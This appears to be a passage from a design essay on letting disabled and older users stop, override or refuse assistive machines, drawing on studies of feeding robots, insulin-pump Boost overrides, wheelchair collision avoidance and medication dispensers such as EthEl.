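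Those figures are for starting a task, and stopping one by gaze raises further problems. Two participants did not know whether the robot would stop if they looked away. A designer has to decide whether looking away stops the robot and tell the user, because a person who dislikes what the arm is doing may either stare at it or turn away. One participant who knew robots well complained that the emergency stop was badly placed. Drooping eyelids, a squint or fatigue can disturb eye tracking, so people with any of these would probably get worse results than these participants.

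Head movement gives more continuous control. *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson, 2025) describes a head-worn sensor that converts the tilt of the wearer's head into movements of a robot. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, used it at home for seven days. He needed no screen in front of his face, which made it easier to watch the robot and to use it close to his body. Steering was hard work, and he fetched a can in 70% less time when software lined the gripper up with it for him. Evans was the only user in this trial and has taken part in many robotics studies, so his results show what is possible but may not be typical.

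Evans changed the robot's mode with a separate clicker. A second input like this is a good place for a stop control, because a user who is steering with their head cannot also shake it to mean no.

A spoken objection needs no hands and can include a reason. But a feeding robot's user often has her mouth full, and her voice may change when she is tired or in pain. Automatic captions depend on the same kind of speech recognition a robot would use, and people told Hanuschock and Silverman that captions had trouble with accents, unusual voices and background noise. One person used them for video calls with a nearly deaf grandmother, and they worked badly for the grandmother's speech and whenever her roommate had the television on.

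No single way of telling the machine to stop is safe enough, so the user should have two that depend on different abilities, such as a switch by the knee and a spoken word. Either one alone must be enough to stop the machine. If each failed one time in ten, and they failed independently, both would fail together only one time in a hundred. In practice, fatigue affects speech and movement together, so both will fail more often than that.

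### Feeling in control without a control

Gupta and colleagues argue that people can feel in control of robots that respond to their ordinary behaviour "even if they don't actually have any explicit control input". Much of their evidence comes from the feeding robot that senses chewing, talking and head movements. The original experiment with that robot allows a closer test of the claim.

In *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) had 15 people without motor impairments eat with that robot while straps limited their movement. Each person tried three ways of timing the bites. The first relied on the sensors. In the second, they opened their mouth towards a camera to call for a bite. In the third, the robot brought food every 45 seconds whatever they did. With each method, they ate three bites alone and three more during a conversation.

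Thirteen of the 15 people ranked the sensors first overall, but the sensors scored no higher than the open-mouth signal for feeling in control during the conversation. Both averaged 5.1 on a seven-point scale, while the timer averaged 3.3. So people can feel about as much in control when a robot responds to their behaviour as when they give it a signal.

But when asked to say in words which methods they had felt most in control of, seven of the 15 people named the open-mouth signal, two named the sensors, and one named the timer. The other five rated the signal and the sensors about equally or gave mixed answers. So several people preferred the sensors even though they felt more in control with the explicit signal. Choosing a more pleasant meal is reasonable, but designers should not conclude from that choice that these people had no use for an explicit control.

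One participant said that to turn down food from the sensor version, they had to think of something that would make it pause, such as talking, chewing or pretending to chew. Another, who spoke slowly and paused between ideas, felt the robot was "smothering me with food". A third had to stay unnaturally still to get any food. None of these 15 participants needed a feeding robot, but slow speech and involuntary movement are common among people who do.

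In the open-mouth version, the robot completed the whole movement once the camera had detected an open mouth, and one participant disliked being unable to change their mind. With the sensors, users could change their minds, because talking or moving would halt the spoon. The experiment compared ways of timing a bite, and no version included a signal users could give deliberately to stop the robot.

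Two people with motor impairments, one with a spinal cord injury and one with multiple sclerosis, then tried the sensors at home with a different robot. They could set how readily it advanced, and one chose the most cautious of five levels while the other chose the least cautious. Both gave the highest possible score for feeling in control when eating alone, and slightly lower scores when eating in company. They did not try the other two versions in this study, although both had used manual controls with the same robot before.

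For these two, the researchers had changed the software so that the robot ignored the sensors in the last five centimetres. Earlier participants had accidentally stopped the spoon by opening their mouths in anticipation. The change solved that problem by removing the user's influence when a mistake is most unpleasant. The robot kept its other safety features, but the woman noticed that it did not respond to one head movement.

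The software is also too inaccurate to serve as a stop button. To train it, the researchers had six people move the spoon themselves by holding down a button. At its standard setting, the software's stop and go commands matched theirs 67% of the time. The errors matter little for pacing a meal, because many moments are acceptable for a bite, but a stop button has to be much more reliable.

The second robot that Gupta and colleagues discuss reads facial expressions, and 26 people without motor impairments tried it. One said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions". The robot responds to reactions by changing its speed and distance, so this person may have had less control than they felt they had. A single researcher sorted the comments about each robot into themes, so the paper's counts are rather imprecise.

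The claim holds for comfort and rhythm, but the user still needs an explicit stop, and Gupta and colleagues allow for adding one as a safety override. One of the 15 diners suggested combining the two signals, so that the user opens their mouth to request a bite and the sensors slow or stop the arm on its way. The explicit stop should take priority over both and keep working in the last five centimetres. There it should make the arm back away, because an arm that only freezes may leave a fork between the user's teeth.

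The six people who held down a button had the most direct control, because the spoon stopped whenever they let go. This suits someone who can press steadily for several seconds, but it is tiring for a weak hand and dangerous for a hand that may clench in a spasm and keep the spoon moving.

### When the device words the objection

A person who cannot speak may have to object through a communication aid. Someone who selects letters with her eyes or a switch may manage fewer than ten words a minute, so she has good reason to accept the phrases the aid predicts.

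When software helps a user write an objection, a wrong suggestion can turn it into agreement. Suppose she wants to tell her carer, "No water, it hurts to swallow." She gets as far as "No w" and her communication aid suggests "No worries!" If she selects it by mistake, the carer hears her agree and brings the glass. Correcting the message takes her another minute, and by then the carer may have the glass at her lips.

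Predictive text is likely to hinder objections more than other messages, because it puts likely phrases first and most people say yes and thank you far more often than they complain. An aid that expands a few letters into a polite sentence could also turn "stop" into "Could we take a short break?", which a busy carer may feel free to put off. The user should decide how polite or rude a refusal sounds, because its tone is part of its content.

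The simplest protection is a small set of phrases that the software never rewrites, reorders or hides. It should include "No", "Stop" and "That is not what I meant", and the user should add her own. Each should take one selection and come out at once, even in the middle of another sentence. She also needs a way to turn prediction off and spell, for when she objects to the aid itself. If a carer or a care system records what she agreed to, the record should show which words she chose and which the software supplied.

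Sometimes a machine has to recognise the synthetic voice of a user's communication aid. One respondent complained to Hanuschock and Silverman that AI captions are "horrible at transcribing speech that is generated by some AAC devices" (AAC devices are communication aids). A robot that takes spoken commands could have the same trouble. Makers can avoid this by letting the aid send its stop signal to the robot electronically, so that the robot does not have to recognise speech.

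### Seeing the effect and making it last

After a user signals an objection, the machine should confirm what it has done in a form the user can perceive, such as a spoken "stopped" for a blind person or a vibration for someone who is deaf. The confirmation should also make clear how long the change will last. If a user objects to an exercise prompt, "No more exercise today" is better than "I've stopped" because the user learns that the change covers only today and can ask for a longer one. A line on the screen can help someone with memory problems understand, an hour later, why the robot is standing still.

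To make a lasting change, users have to alter a setting, and settings menus are hard work for people who select one item at a time. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, looked for an easier method. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then said how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay.

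Each person gave those views in three ways. A questionnaire took a little over four minutes on average, and commenting freely, by speech or typing, took a little over six. The free comments ranged from four words to 226. In the third method, people chose between pairs of settings. The full set was 153 comparisons, and people had done about 41 when the researchers stopped them after half an hour. People found the comparisons the most burdensome by every measure. The questionnaire and the free comments were similarly burdensome, though the free comments were slightly less demanding mentally and physically.

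A language model then turned the free comments into rules, for instance that the robot should stay farther away when it approaches from the side. Two experts traced the 42 preferences the model had inferred and found all of them in the finished rules. The participants mostly agreed with the rules drawn from their own comments, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe.

This is encouraging for people who can describe what they want. All ten could speak or type, and their scores for thinking and communication were close to the maximum, so we can learn little from the results about people with dementia or very limited speech. They also judged the rules without living with a robot that followed them. The software could adjust only three things. If a man had complained that the robot put his cup on the wrong side, the software would have had no rule to change. An objection that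 fits no setting should go to a person who can alter the product, and the user should be told that it has been passed on.

A short questionnaire was the quicker method and may be enough for a household with few settings. Free comments are more valuable when the user's complaint is one the designers didn't anticipate. With either method, the machine should read the new rule back in plain words before applying it and offer an easy way to undo it. The therapists in the study wanted the robot to reduce its announcements by itself as users grew comfortable. Users might welcome that change, but they wouldn't have requested it, so the robot should propose it and wait for an answer.

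If a user forgets his earlier objections, the system needs to keep count of them. After he refuses the same prompt several times, the system can ask him at a calm moment whether he would like the prompt at a different time or not at all. It should use the count to help him change the rule that triggers the prompt, and he should decide whether anyone else sees the count.

### Testing the stop control

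If a maker reports that its stop control worked in all 60 trials, that result rules out only failure rates above about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A control that failed 5% of the time would have a 4.6% chance of working 60 times in a row (0.95⁶⁰). A control that failed 1% of the time would pass the same test more than half the time.

Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. The figures in the last column are for a user who needs to stop the machine three times a week.

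| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15 a year |
| 60 | 4.9% | 8 a year |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3 a year |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1 or 2 a year |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in about six years |

Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the same conclusion requires about 475 trials in total. When engineers change the design after a failure, they should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different design.

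These calculations treat all trials as alike, but results can differ from person to person. A switch may work every time for nine users and never for the tenth, whose hand turns the other way. If a control is useless to one user in 20, a test with ten users will miss that problem about 60% of the time. The maker should therefore report results for each person. Students wearing straps to simulate an impairment are no substitute for people who have it, so a buyer should ask whether anyone in the test had the same impairments as the intended user.

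A test rig can check thousands of times that a pressed switch stops the arm, but only trials with the user can show whether she can give the signal and whether the device detects it. Nobody should ask a tired, disabled woman to press a switch 300 times in an afternoon, but ten trials a day for a month would reach the same total. They should happen during real meals and transfers, including late in the day when she is tired, and while she is talking, chewing or leaning to one side.

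The tester should record whether the arm stops after each signal and how far it travels first. The feeding software in the WAFFLE experiment issued a command twice a second, so a signal could wait half a second for a response. A spoon moving at ten centimetres a second would cover five centimetres in that time. The tester should also count unwanted stops, because a user whose feeding arm stops every time she coughs will ask somebody to switch the control off.

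Some trials should test whether the user notices mistakes and gets them corrected. If she agrees beforehand, the tester can plant mistakes without telling her when, such as having the robot bring the wrong food or the app misread the label on a tin. The planted mistakes should never involve medicines. If she notices only six out of ten, she can object to at most six, however well the button for objecting works.

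## Letting the user override the system within limits

A stop control doesn't help someone who wants a machine to do more. If an insulin pump is giving its user too little insulin, switching it off will make her worse. She needs a way to raise the dose at once, but too large a dose could kill her. A designer can give her a bounded override, which works immediately but only within preset limits on size or time. Automated insulin delivery is a good example to study because researchers have data from thousands of people who use a bounded override at home.

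### How the machine doses insulin

Insulin moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells, and the amount a person with type 1 diabetes needs changes with food, exercise, illness and hormones. The algorithm uses readings from the sensor under the skin to estimate future glucose levels and adjusts the pump, typically every five to ten minutes, according to *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024). The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

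Too much insulin makes glucose drop too low. The person may become confused, fall or have a seizure, and a severe low can be fatal. With too little insulin, glucose rises, and years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. If the body has almost no insulin, acids build up in the blood, a condition called ketoacidosis, which can also be fatal.

A wrong dose of insulin takes time to show, because insulin given under the skin has its greatest effect 90 to 180 minutes later, and nobody can take it out again. Makers therefore limit how much the algorithm may give on its own. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) explains that, because of these limits, systems can have difficulty when a user needs far more insulin than usual, for example during an illness or before a period.

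### The Boost button

The Cambridge system, CamAPS FX, is a phone app that links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. Users can press a button called Boost and choose how long it lasts. During that time the algorithm gives insulin as if the user needed about 35% more than usual. It still aims for the same glucose level, by default about 104 mg/dL, and still responds to the sensor, so the increase is smaller if glucose begins to fall quickly. Boost ends when glucose reaches the target, even if the user asked for longer.

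A second button, Ease-off, raises the glucose target and reduces insulin delivery, which is useful before exercise. It stops insulin altogether if glucose falls below 126 mg/dL.

With Boost, the user decides that she needs more insulin, but the algorithm still sets each dose. She can also override the algorithm fully by giving herself a dose by hand, but it can't withdraw that insulin if she has misjudged. *Adolescents’ Experiences of Using a Smartphone Application Hosting a Closed-loop Algorithm* (Rankin, Kimbell and colleagues, 2021) reports how 18 adolescents compared the app with an earlier version that had no Boost. One used to give a dose, wait 20 or 30 minutes, see no change and dose again ("corrections, corrections, corrections"). This is risky because insulin takes at least an hour and a half to peak.

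### What the safety figures show

Ware and colleagues looked back at eight weeks of data from 76 people aged 1 to 80 who had used the system at home in four trials. They sorted each person's days into those with at least 30 minutes of Boost (1,785 days in all) and those with none (2,148), and compared the two.

| Average time per day | Days with Boost | Days without Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 46 minutes | 47 minutes |
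| Below 54 mg/dL | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Above 300 mg/dL | 34 minutes | 14 minutes |

Neither difference in low glucose was statistically significant. Based on the 95% confidence interval, time below 70 mg/dL is unlikely to have increased by more than about a minute a day on average.

Days with Boost had more very high readings, most likely because people start Boost when their glucose is high. Royston, Bergford and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″*, found that users' glucose averaged 229 mg/dL when they started it. Nobody recorded users' reasons, so this explanation is an inference, though a strong one.

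The same reasoning makes the result for lows less reassuring. A day with unusually high glucose would ordinarily have fewer lows, so if days with Boost had as many as other days, Boost may have caused some of them. The comparison also counted each day from midnight to midnight, so if a user pressed Boost at eleven at night and went low at two in the morning, the low counted towards the following day. Ware and colleagues acknowledge that they could have underestimated delayed lows and that their method can't show whether Boost works. They also left out anyone with fewer than ten days with Boost or fewer than ten without it, which would exclude a person who tried Boost twice, had a bad low and never used it again.

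The real-world data set is much larger, covering 7,464 users over a year. They typically used Boost about four times a week, for 65 minutes at a time. One user had a severe low while Boost was on, having started it shortly after manually taking too much insulin. Users spent almost no time below 70 mg/dL while Boost was on, but this is weak evidence because their glucose was high when they started it and the measurement excluded the time after it ended.

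A typical Boost ends before most of its effect arrives. *Impact of Ultra-Rapid Insulin on Boost and Ease-Off* (Royston, Boughton and colleagues, 2024) analysed two trials with 51 adults. Glucose had typically fallen by 14 to 27 mg/dL one hour after Boost started, depending on the insulin, and by 43 to 66 mg/dL after two hours.

These analyses, all from the Cambridge group that developed the algorithm, show that people of all ages can use Boost often without obvious harm. To measure its effect, researchers could switch the button on in randomly chosen weeks and compare all the lows in those weeks with all those in the other weeks.

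### Entering food that nobody ate

Without a suitable override, some users enter a meal they haven't eaten, and the system delivers insulin for it. In Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues (2022), *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, two of 12 women described doing this with "fake carbs". Two adults among the ten trial participants in Burnside, Haitana and colleagues (2023), *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*, also entered extra carbohydrate. These two needed the most insulin each day.

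These interviews can't measure how common the practice is, and all 22 participants used open-source systems, which people with diabetes developed themselves. But it evidently happens with commercial systems too, because MiniMed, which makes one, tells users not to do it ("Don't automate the automation"). MiniMed warns that false entries can cause low blood sugar and affect how the algorithm delivers insulin.

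Entering imaginary carbohydrates to get more insulin is dangerous. Suppose a woman takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. If she enters 30 imaginary grams, she gets three units with no food to match them. The algorithm also predicts that those 30 grams will raise her glucose, so it may be slow to cut insulin delivery when her glucose falls. One of the women explained the trick this way: "The Loop thinks I still have carbohydrates". If she had pressed a button like Boost, the software would have correctly registered that she wanted more insulin and that no food was coming.

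When a user logs a meal she didn't eat to get more insulin, designers should take it as a sign that a limit has failed. The maker restricted the dose for safety, but she got the insulin anyway, by a route with less protection. The false entry can also mislead her doctor and any algorithm that learns from her past meals. A warning may stop some people from logging false meals, but they will still be short of insulin.

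Many systems make it easier to ask for less insulin than for more. In Kadiyala and colleagues' comparison of six commercial systems, five had a mode for exercise and only two had one for extra insulin. The makers' caution is understandable, because low blood sugar can harm someone within an hour. But users who can't request extra insulin directly have a reason to enter a meal they haven't eaten.

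Adding an override isn't always enough. The women who entered false meals could already override their systems by raising all their insulin settings by a chosen percentage, but this had not worked for one of them. A maker who wants to know why should ask users directly and promise that nobody will lose their device for answering honestly. Two of the people Burnside and colleagues interviewed had worried about having to give up their publicly funded pumps.

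Some workarounds are harmless and show which features a system lacks. One woman recorded the first day of her period in a field meant for the age of her insulin, so she could see it beside her glucose readings.

### When it is better to leave the system alone

Users are sometimes wrong to intervene. Some participants in the New Zealand trial overrode the system early on because they doubted it, and later judged this counterproductive. They came to trust it by watching its graphs. One adult was anxious for a day or two, then realised that "it was actually doing a better job than what I do".

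People can also be very happy with almost no control over the system. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues, 2024) reports what eleven people said about eight weeks with a Cambridge system that needed no information about meals. Several described it as a holiday from diabetes. All 18 people who answered a questionnaire said they were happy to have their glucose controlled automatically. They had volunteered for a trial of full automation, so they may have been more willing than most to hand over control.

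Even so, everyone interviewed found Boost and Ease-off helpful. Two wanted to be able to tell the system in advance about a big meal. One questionnaire respondent wanted a stronger override, because the algorithm often kept giving insulin when glucose was already below target. These people were glad to stop making dozens of small decisions a day, but still wanted to step in occasionally.

People who use automated insulin systems may not have to choose permanently between announcing meals and leaving them to the system. In January 2026 no commercial system had clearance to run without meal announcements, according to *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026), but users of some open-source systems could already decide at each meal how much to enter. In a trial of one of these systems, people who stopped announcing meals for 12 weeks kept their glucose in range 66% of the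 time, compared with 69% for those who continued. Some people would accept that difference to avoid announcing meals for an evening.

Automation that works well can also make people less attentive. Some of the adolescents who liked the Cambridge app said they now sometimes forgot their mealtime doses. Designers can't assume that users who rarely intervene will remember how to use an override, so it should be simple enough to use without practice.

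### Five choices for the designer

The first choice is how large an override to allow. It should cover the ordinary variation in what users need, or they will look for a way around the limit. Women in the menstrual cycle study reported needing up to 35% more insulin in the second half of their cycle, though some needed no change and a few needed less, so a single fixed size will suit some users better than others. The maker could let each user choose a size in advance, up to a ceiling, when she is well and has time to think.

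The ceiling should apply to everything she has asked for, including manual doses. The severe low in the real-world data followed a manual dose and then Boost, each of which might have been safe alone. Before starting Boost, the app could show how much insulin is still active and warn her if the combination looks dangerous.

Next, the designer decides how long the override can last and what ends it early. The user usually knows more than the software about how long an illness or a heavy meal will affect her, so she should set the duration. One user of the fully automated system wanted more guidance on this, and a suggested duration would help. The override should also end automatically once it has had its intended effect, in case she falls asleep or forgets to turn it off. This works for Boost because the sensor measures what the user wants to change.

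Feedback has to account for how quickly an override takes effect. Boost does little in its first hour, so a user who sees only a flat line on a graph could be tempted to give another dose. A message such as "Boost is on. Expect most of the change after an hour" would give her a reason to wait.

A record of overrides, such as a count of refused reminders, can show that a setting needs to change. If she uses Boost every evening at eight, the app should offer to change the evening setting. She should control who sees the record, because some users of these systems told researchers that they feared judgement when clinicians could see their data. A person who expects to be scolded for pressing Boost may go back to entering meals they haven't eaten.

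Users must also be able to reach the override. Several adolescents had trouble because their schools restricted phones, and one checked the app with a hand inside a school bag. A second control on the pump would let them override the system without a phone.

### A wheelchair that won't approach the table

The same choices arise with collision avoidance on a powered wheelchair. If the software stops the chair 30 centimetres from any obstacle, the user can't get her knees under a table or pass through a narrow doorway. She might put tape over a sensor, a workaround similar to entering imaginary food. A "close approach" button would be safer. The wheelchair figures in this table are illustrative, and a maker would have to test them with users.

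| Choice | Boost | Close approach |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Assumes about 35% more insulin need | Chair may touch an obstacle, at no more than 0.2 metres per second |
| Duration | User sets it | One minute; another press extends it |
| Automatic end | Glucose reaches the target | A metre of clear space around the chair |
| Feedback | App shows that Boost is on | Quiet tone while it is on; a different tone ten seconds before it ends |
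| Record | Glucose and insulin history that the user can share | Count of uses, which stays on the chair unless she shares it |

The important limit is speed, because the energy of a collision grows with the square of speed (½ × mass × speed²). A wheelchair and user weighing 200 kilograms together have 225 joules of energy at 1.5 metres per second but only 4 joules at 0.2 metres per second. At the lower speed, the user can nudge a table leg without much harm.

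The comparison with insulin is imperfect because a wrong dose mainly harms the person who asked for it, whereas a wheelchair can run over somebody else's foot. If the sensors can tell people from furniture, the chair should still stop for people. If they can't, the speed limit has to be low enough to protect bystanders too.

The chair's override is easier to undo than Boost, because the chair can stop almost as soon as its user lets go of the joystick, while insulin goes on working for hours after Boost ends. But the chair's override is harder to end automatically. When Boost runs out, the user returns to normal dosing, which is usually safe. If close approach ran out while the chair's user was halfway through a doorway, the software could trap her there, so the chair should let her finish the manoeuvre at low speed.

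The biggest difference is how far the override can rely on the sensor. Boost is safe only if the glucose reading is roughly right, and a user who doubts the reading can prick her finger and check. A wheelchair user may need to override the software because its sensor is wrong, for instance when the sensor registers a hanging curtain or tall grass as a wall. An override that works only when the same sensor shows a clear path would fail her then. On a road crossing, standing still could be the most dangerous thing the chair could do. She therefore needs a second control that lets her drive slowly whatever the sensors report.

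## Responding when the user refuses a reminder or a treatment

A user overrides a pump or a wheelchair because she wants it to do something different. A reminder prompts her to do something, and she only has to decline. Whether her refusal has any effect depends on how the device responds.

### Six steps after a no

Suppose a woman of 80 takes a water tablet for her heart at nine every morning, and it sends her to the toilet repeatedly for a few hours. One morning her dispenser announces the tablet and she says no. The dispenser should respond in six steps:

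1. Check that it has understood her.
2. Ask once for a reason, if the answer could change the plan.
3. State the consequence of missing the dose, once.
4. Accept her decision.
5. Offer a later time, if a late dose is safe.
6. Record what happened.

A woman refuses her diuretic tablet because she is going to a funeral at ten and doesn't want to spend it looking for a toilet. The dispenser tells her that her ankles may swell by evening if she misses the tablet altogether. It accepts her refusal and offers the tablet again at two o'clock.

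The first step is possible only if the user has a way to say no. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a simulation in which residents can either acknowledge a robot's medication reminder or snooze it. One resident snoozes the reminder, later acknowledges it, and then doesn't take the medicine. The robot cannot tell whether she forgot, was interrupted or decided against it. Letting residents answer "taken", "later" or "no" would remove most of that doubt.

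It is worth asking why a user refused when somebody can act on the answer. In 2024, retired people trained as co-researchers interviewed 11 older adults and six relatives in Norway about medicines at home. *The Need to Feel Safe* (Olsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which include several refusals with good reasons. One person kept fainting after a hospital changed a medicine, and the hospital had to change it back. Another was given an unfamiliar pill and said, "I'm not taking this. What is it?" The staff explained it afterwards, but could have done so before. If no answer would change anything, as with a vitamin tablet, the machine shouldn't ask, because the user doesn't owe it a justification.

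A pharmacist should write in advance, for each medicine, an explanation of what could happen if the user refuses it, because a chatbot that improvises one may get it wrong or exaggerate to persuade the user. The pharmacist should also set the latest safe time for each dose. After that time, the dispenser should tell the user what to do about the missed dose, because taking two doses close together can be dangerous.

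Accepting the refusal means the machine drops the subject and doesn't withhold other help, such as Marie's glass of water, to change the user's mind. The record should contain facts useful to Marie and her doctor, such as "declined at 9:00, going out, taken at 14:00". A label like "non-compliant" leaves out the reason. Whether anyone else receives the record or an alert depends on what she has separately agreed to.

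If a treatment is already under way when the user says no, the machine should stop before asking any questions. If stopping abruptly would be dangerous, it should stop as quickly as is safe. A home dialysis machine, for example, normally has to return the blood in its tubing to the user before they can disconnect.

### When repetition becomes pressure

If the user hasn't answered, a second reminder is reasonable, because she may have been in the shower. After a clear no, the machine should ask again only if something has changed, such as when the later time she chose has arrived. Repetition becomes pressure when it tells her nothing new and only makes refusing more tiring than agreeing. A machine can keep asking all day, whereas a nurse who has asked five times will probably feel awkward or have another patient to see.

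People have the same difficulty in knowing when to stop. One relative told the Norwegian interviewers about a mother who put off her antidepressants because they made her "foggy". The family and the health professionals had tried to persuade her to take them, because she seemed more cheerful when she did. It was worth telling her once that she seemed more cheerful, since she may not have noticed it herself. After that she could weigh the cheerfulness against the fogginess, and her doctor could look for a drug with fewer side effects.

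Agreement after repeated requests is especially misleading when the user forgets having refused. Suppose a man with memory problems has a one in five chance of agreeing to each request, whatever he said before. If a robot asks him five times, he has a 67% chance of agreeing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and if it asks ten times, the chance is 89%. A robot that asked until he agreed would record agreement from a man who refuses four times out of five. Designers should therefore limit the number of requests for each dose and record refusals along with any agreement.

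### How EthEl weighs a refusal

In the 2000s, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built EthEl, a prototype that reminds older people to take medicine, and tried to make it calculate when to accept a refusal. They set out its reasoning explicitly enough for others to check.

The Andersons started with a dilemma that human health workers face. A competent adult has rejected the treatment a health worker recommended, and the worker can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each action, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, on each of three duties from medical ethics: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect autonomy.

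This gave 18 possible cases. The Andersons took the right answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. They gave a learning program four of the cases, plus the same four with the two actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. The program started with a rule so general that it ranked every action above every other. It then narrowed the rule until it fitted the right answers and excluded the wrong ones.

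Under the rule the system learned, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or lose the patient a large benefit. The rule also gave the right answers in the other 14 cases.

In EthEl, notifying an overseer takes the place of trying again. The overseer, most likely a doctor, enters five things about each medicine:

- the time the dose is due
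- the greatest harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable)
- the number of hours that harm takes to develop
- the greatest good the dose could do
- the number of hours before that benefit is lost

As time passes, EthEl raises the scores for reminding the patient and lowers the scores for not reminding her. It reminds her when the rule favours doing so. If she ignores reminders, it uses the same method to decide whether to notify the overseer. If the rule favours neither step, it leaves her alone. The Andersons later built the principle into a robot, which they described in Scientific American.

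### One dose with numbers

*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) gives the scores for one of the Andersons' mildest cases, in which a patient refuses a tablet that would only make her more comfortable. Notifying the overseer scores (0, 1, −2) for harm, good and autonomy, respectively, while not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). Not notifying does no harm and loses only a small benefit, so the system doesn't notify the overseer.

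The right response to a refused antibiotic can change during the day. For example, suppose a dose is due at noon and the patient has disregarded the reminders. The doctor has entered considerable harm (2 points) and some benefit (1 point), both over 12 hours. Assume that both grow evenly and that the software counts only whole points. Respecting a fully autonomous refusal scores 2 points and overriding it scores −2. For a partly autonomous refusal, the scores are 1 and −1.

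| Time | Harm score for notifying | Benefit score for notifying | If the refusal is partly autonomous | If it is fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| 18:00 | 1 | 0 | Notify | Accept |
| 24:00 | 2 | 1 | Notify | Accept |

At six in the evening, notifying the overseer about a partly autonomous refusal scores (1, 0, −1), and not notifying scores (−1, 0, 1). Not notifying would by then do some harm, so under the rule the system notifies the overseer. If the refusal is fully autonomous, the system accepts it even at midnight, when the harm has reached its maximum.

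### Who set the numbers

The right response in that example depends on how autonomous the refusal is, but none of the overseer's five entries covers that. EthEl has no information about whether the patient understands the medicine or has already talked to her doctor about stopping it, so the programmers must have fixed the autonomy scores in advance. The learned rule would protect a competent woman's decision to stop her tablets, but EthEl could still report her because it can't distinguish that decision from forgetfulness.

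Asking her would help, but the Andersons' definition of autonomy causes a further problem. They say a fully autonomous decision must be sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, irrational fears and the effects of medication. If someone refuses a tablet because it makes her foggy, that side effect could therefore make her count as less than fully autonomous.

The patient has no say in any of the numbers. The doctor estimates harm and benefit, and the rule comes from ethicists' judgements. In a later test of software the Andersons built to derive such rules, ethicists agreed with the software on 123 of 140 questions, but the people who would have to live with the reminders may disagree.

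Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, defend their method on the grounds that they derive principles from cases where the right action is clear. They argue that disagreement about extreme dilemmas is no reason to reject the whole field. This is fair, but a patient's refusal of a tablet can be a hard case even when it isn't extreme. Their newer robot has a duty to be faithful to a doctor's instructions, including reminders, so one more duty weighs against a patient who wants a different routine.

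That robot can register that a patient has refused medication. In Anderson and Anderson's (2017) example scores for respecting autonomy, notifying somebody gets −2, a warning gets −1 and a reminder gets 0. Zero is reasonable for a first reminder, but keeping that score for a sixth would treat the pressure of repeated reminders as harmless.

Hooker and Kim object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all, citing evidence that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions and that professionals' intuitions are not much better than other people's. They also doubt that a score can represent autonomy. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison. If each shareholder's gain counts as one point, the manager's autonomy would have to count for more than 10,000 points to protect her, although 2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This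 objection has less force against the learned rule, because the rule doesn't add up points and a fully autonomous refusal stands however much harm follows.

Hooker and Kim would judge reporting a refusal by whether it interferes with something the patient plans to do. In their view, telling a supervisor doesn't by itself interfere, even if the patient would rather the supervisor didn't know. If the report leads to a loss of privileges, they would require that the patient gave informed consent beforehand and had realistic alternatives to consenting.

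The requirement of a realistic alternative matters for dependent users, because someone who must either accept alerts or go without help with her medicines has little choice. But the test gives too little weight to privacy. One of the older adults in Norway said of painkillers, "I don't want others to know what I am using." A report can also interfere with a patient's plans without taking away any of her privileges, for instance if a nurse phones or visits because of it.

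A competent person who has decided to stop a medicine needs a way to tell the dispenser. She could record a standing refusal, which would stop the reminders, and the dispenser could offer to tell her doctor. She could reverse the refusal later, though a doctor should first confirm that restarting the medicine is safe.

### Dispensers in home care

Many home care services already use dispensers that report missed doses. Staff in northern Iceland have used them since 2022, according to Ísland.is' *medication dispensers in home healthcare have proven their value*. Most research on such devices is about whether people take their medicine and like the device, and it contains little about refusal.

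*User Perception of Automated Dose Dispensed Medicine in Home Care* (Mertz, Tornbjerg and Nøhr, 2021) reviewed 11 studies and found that users were generally satisfied. In the largest study, 93% of 1,465 Swedish respondents said automated dispensing helped them take the correct dose, and 90% felt secure using it. Some of the studies covered medicines packed in single-dose bags rather than a machine in the home. Two of the 11 found that about a third of patients may have been unsuitable for automated dispensing, some because they already had few problems with their medicines. None described how a dispenser had changed users' daily lives.

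Mertz and colleagues distinguish people who miss doses by accident from those who choose not to follow their prescription. Reminders can help someone who forgets. For the second group, the review suggests education, which would help someone who has misunderstood the treatment but not someone who understands it well and finds the side effects worse than the illness.

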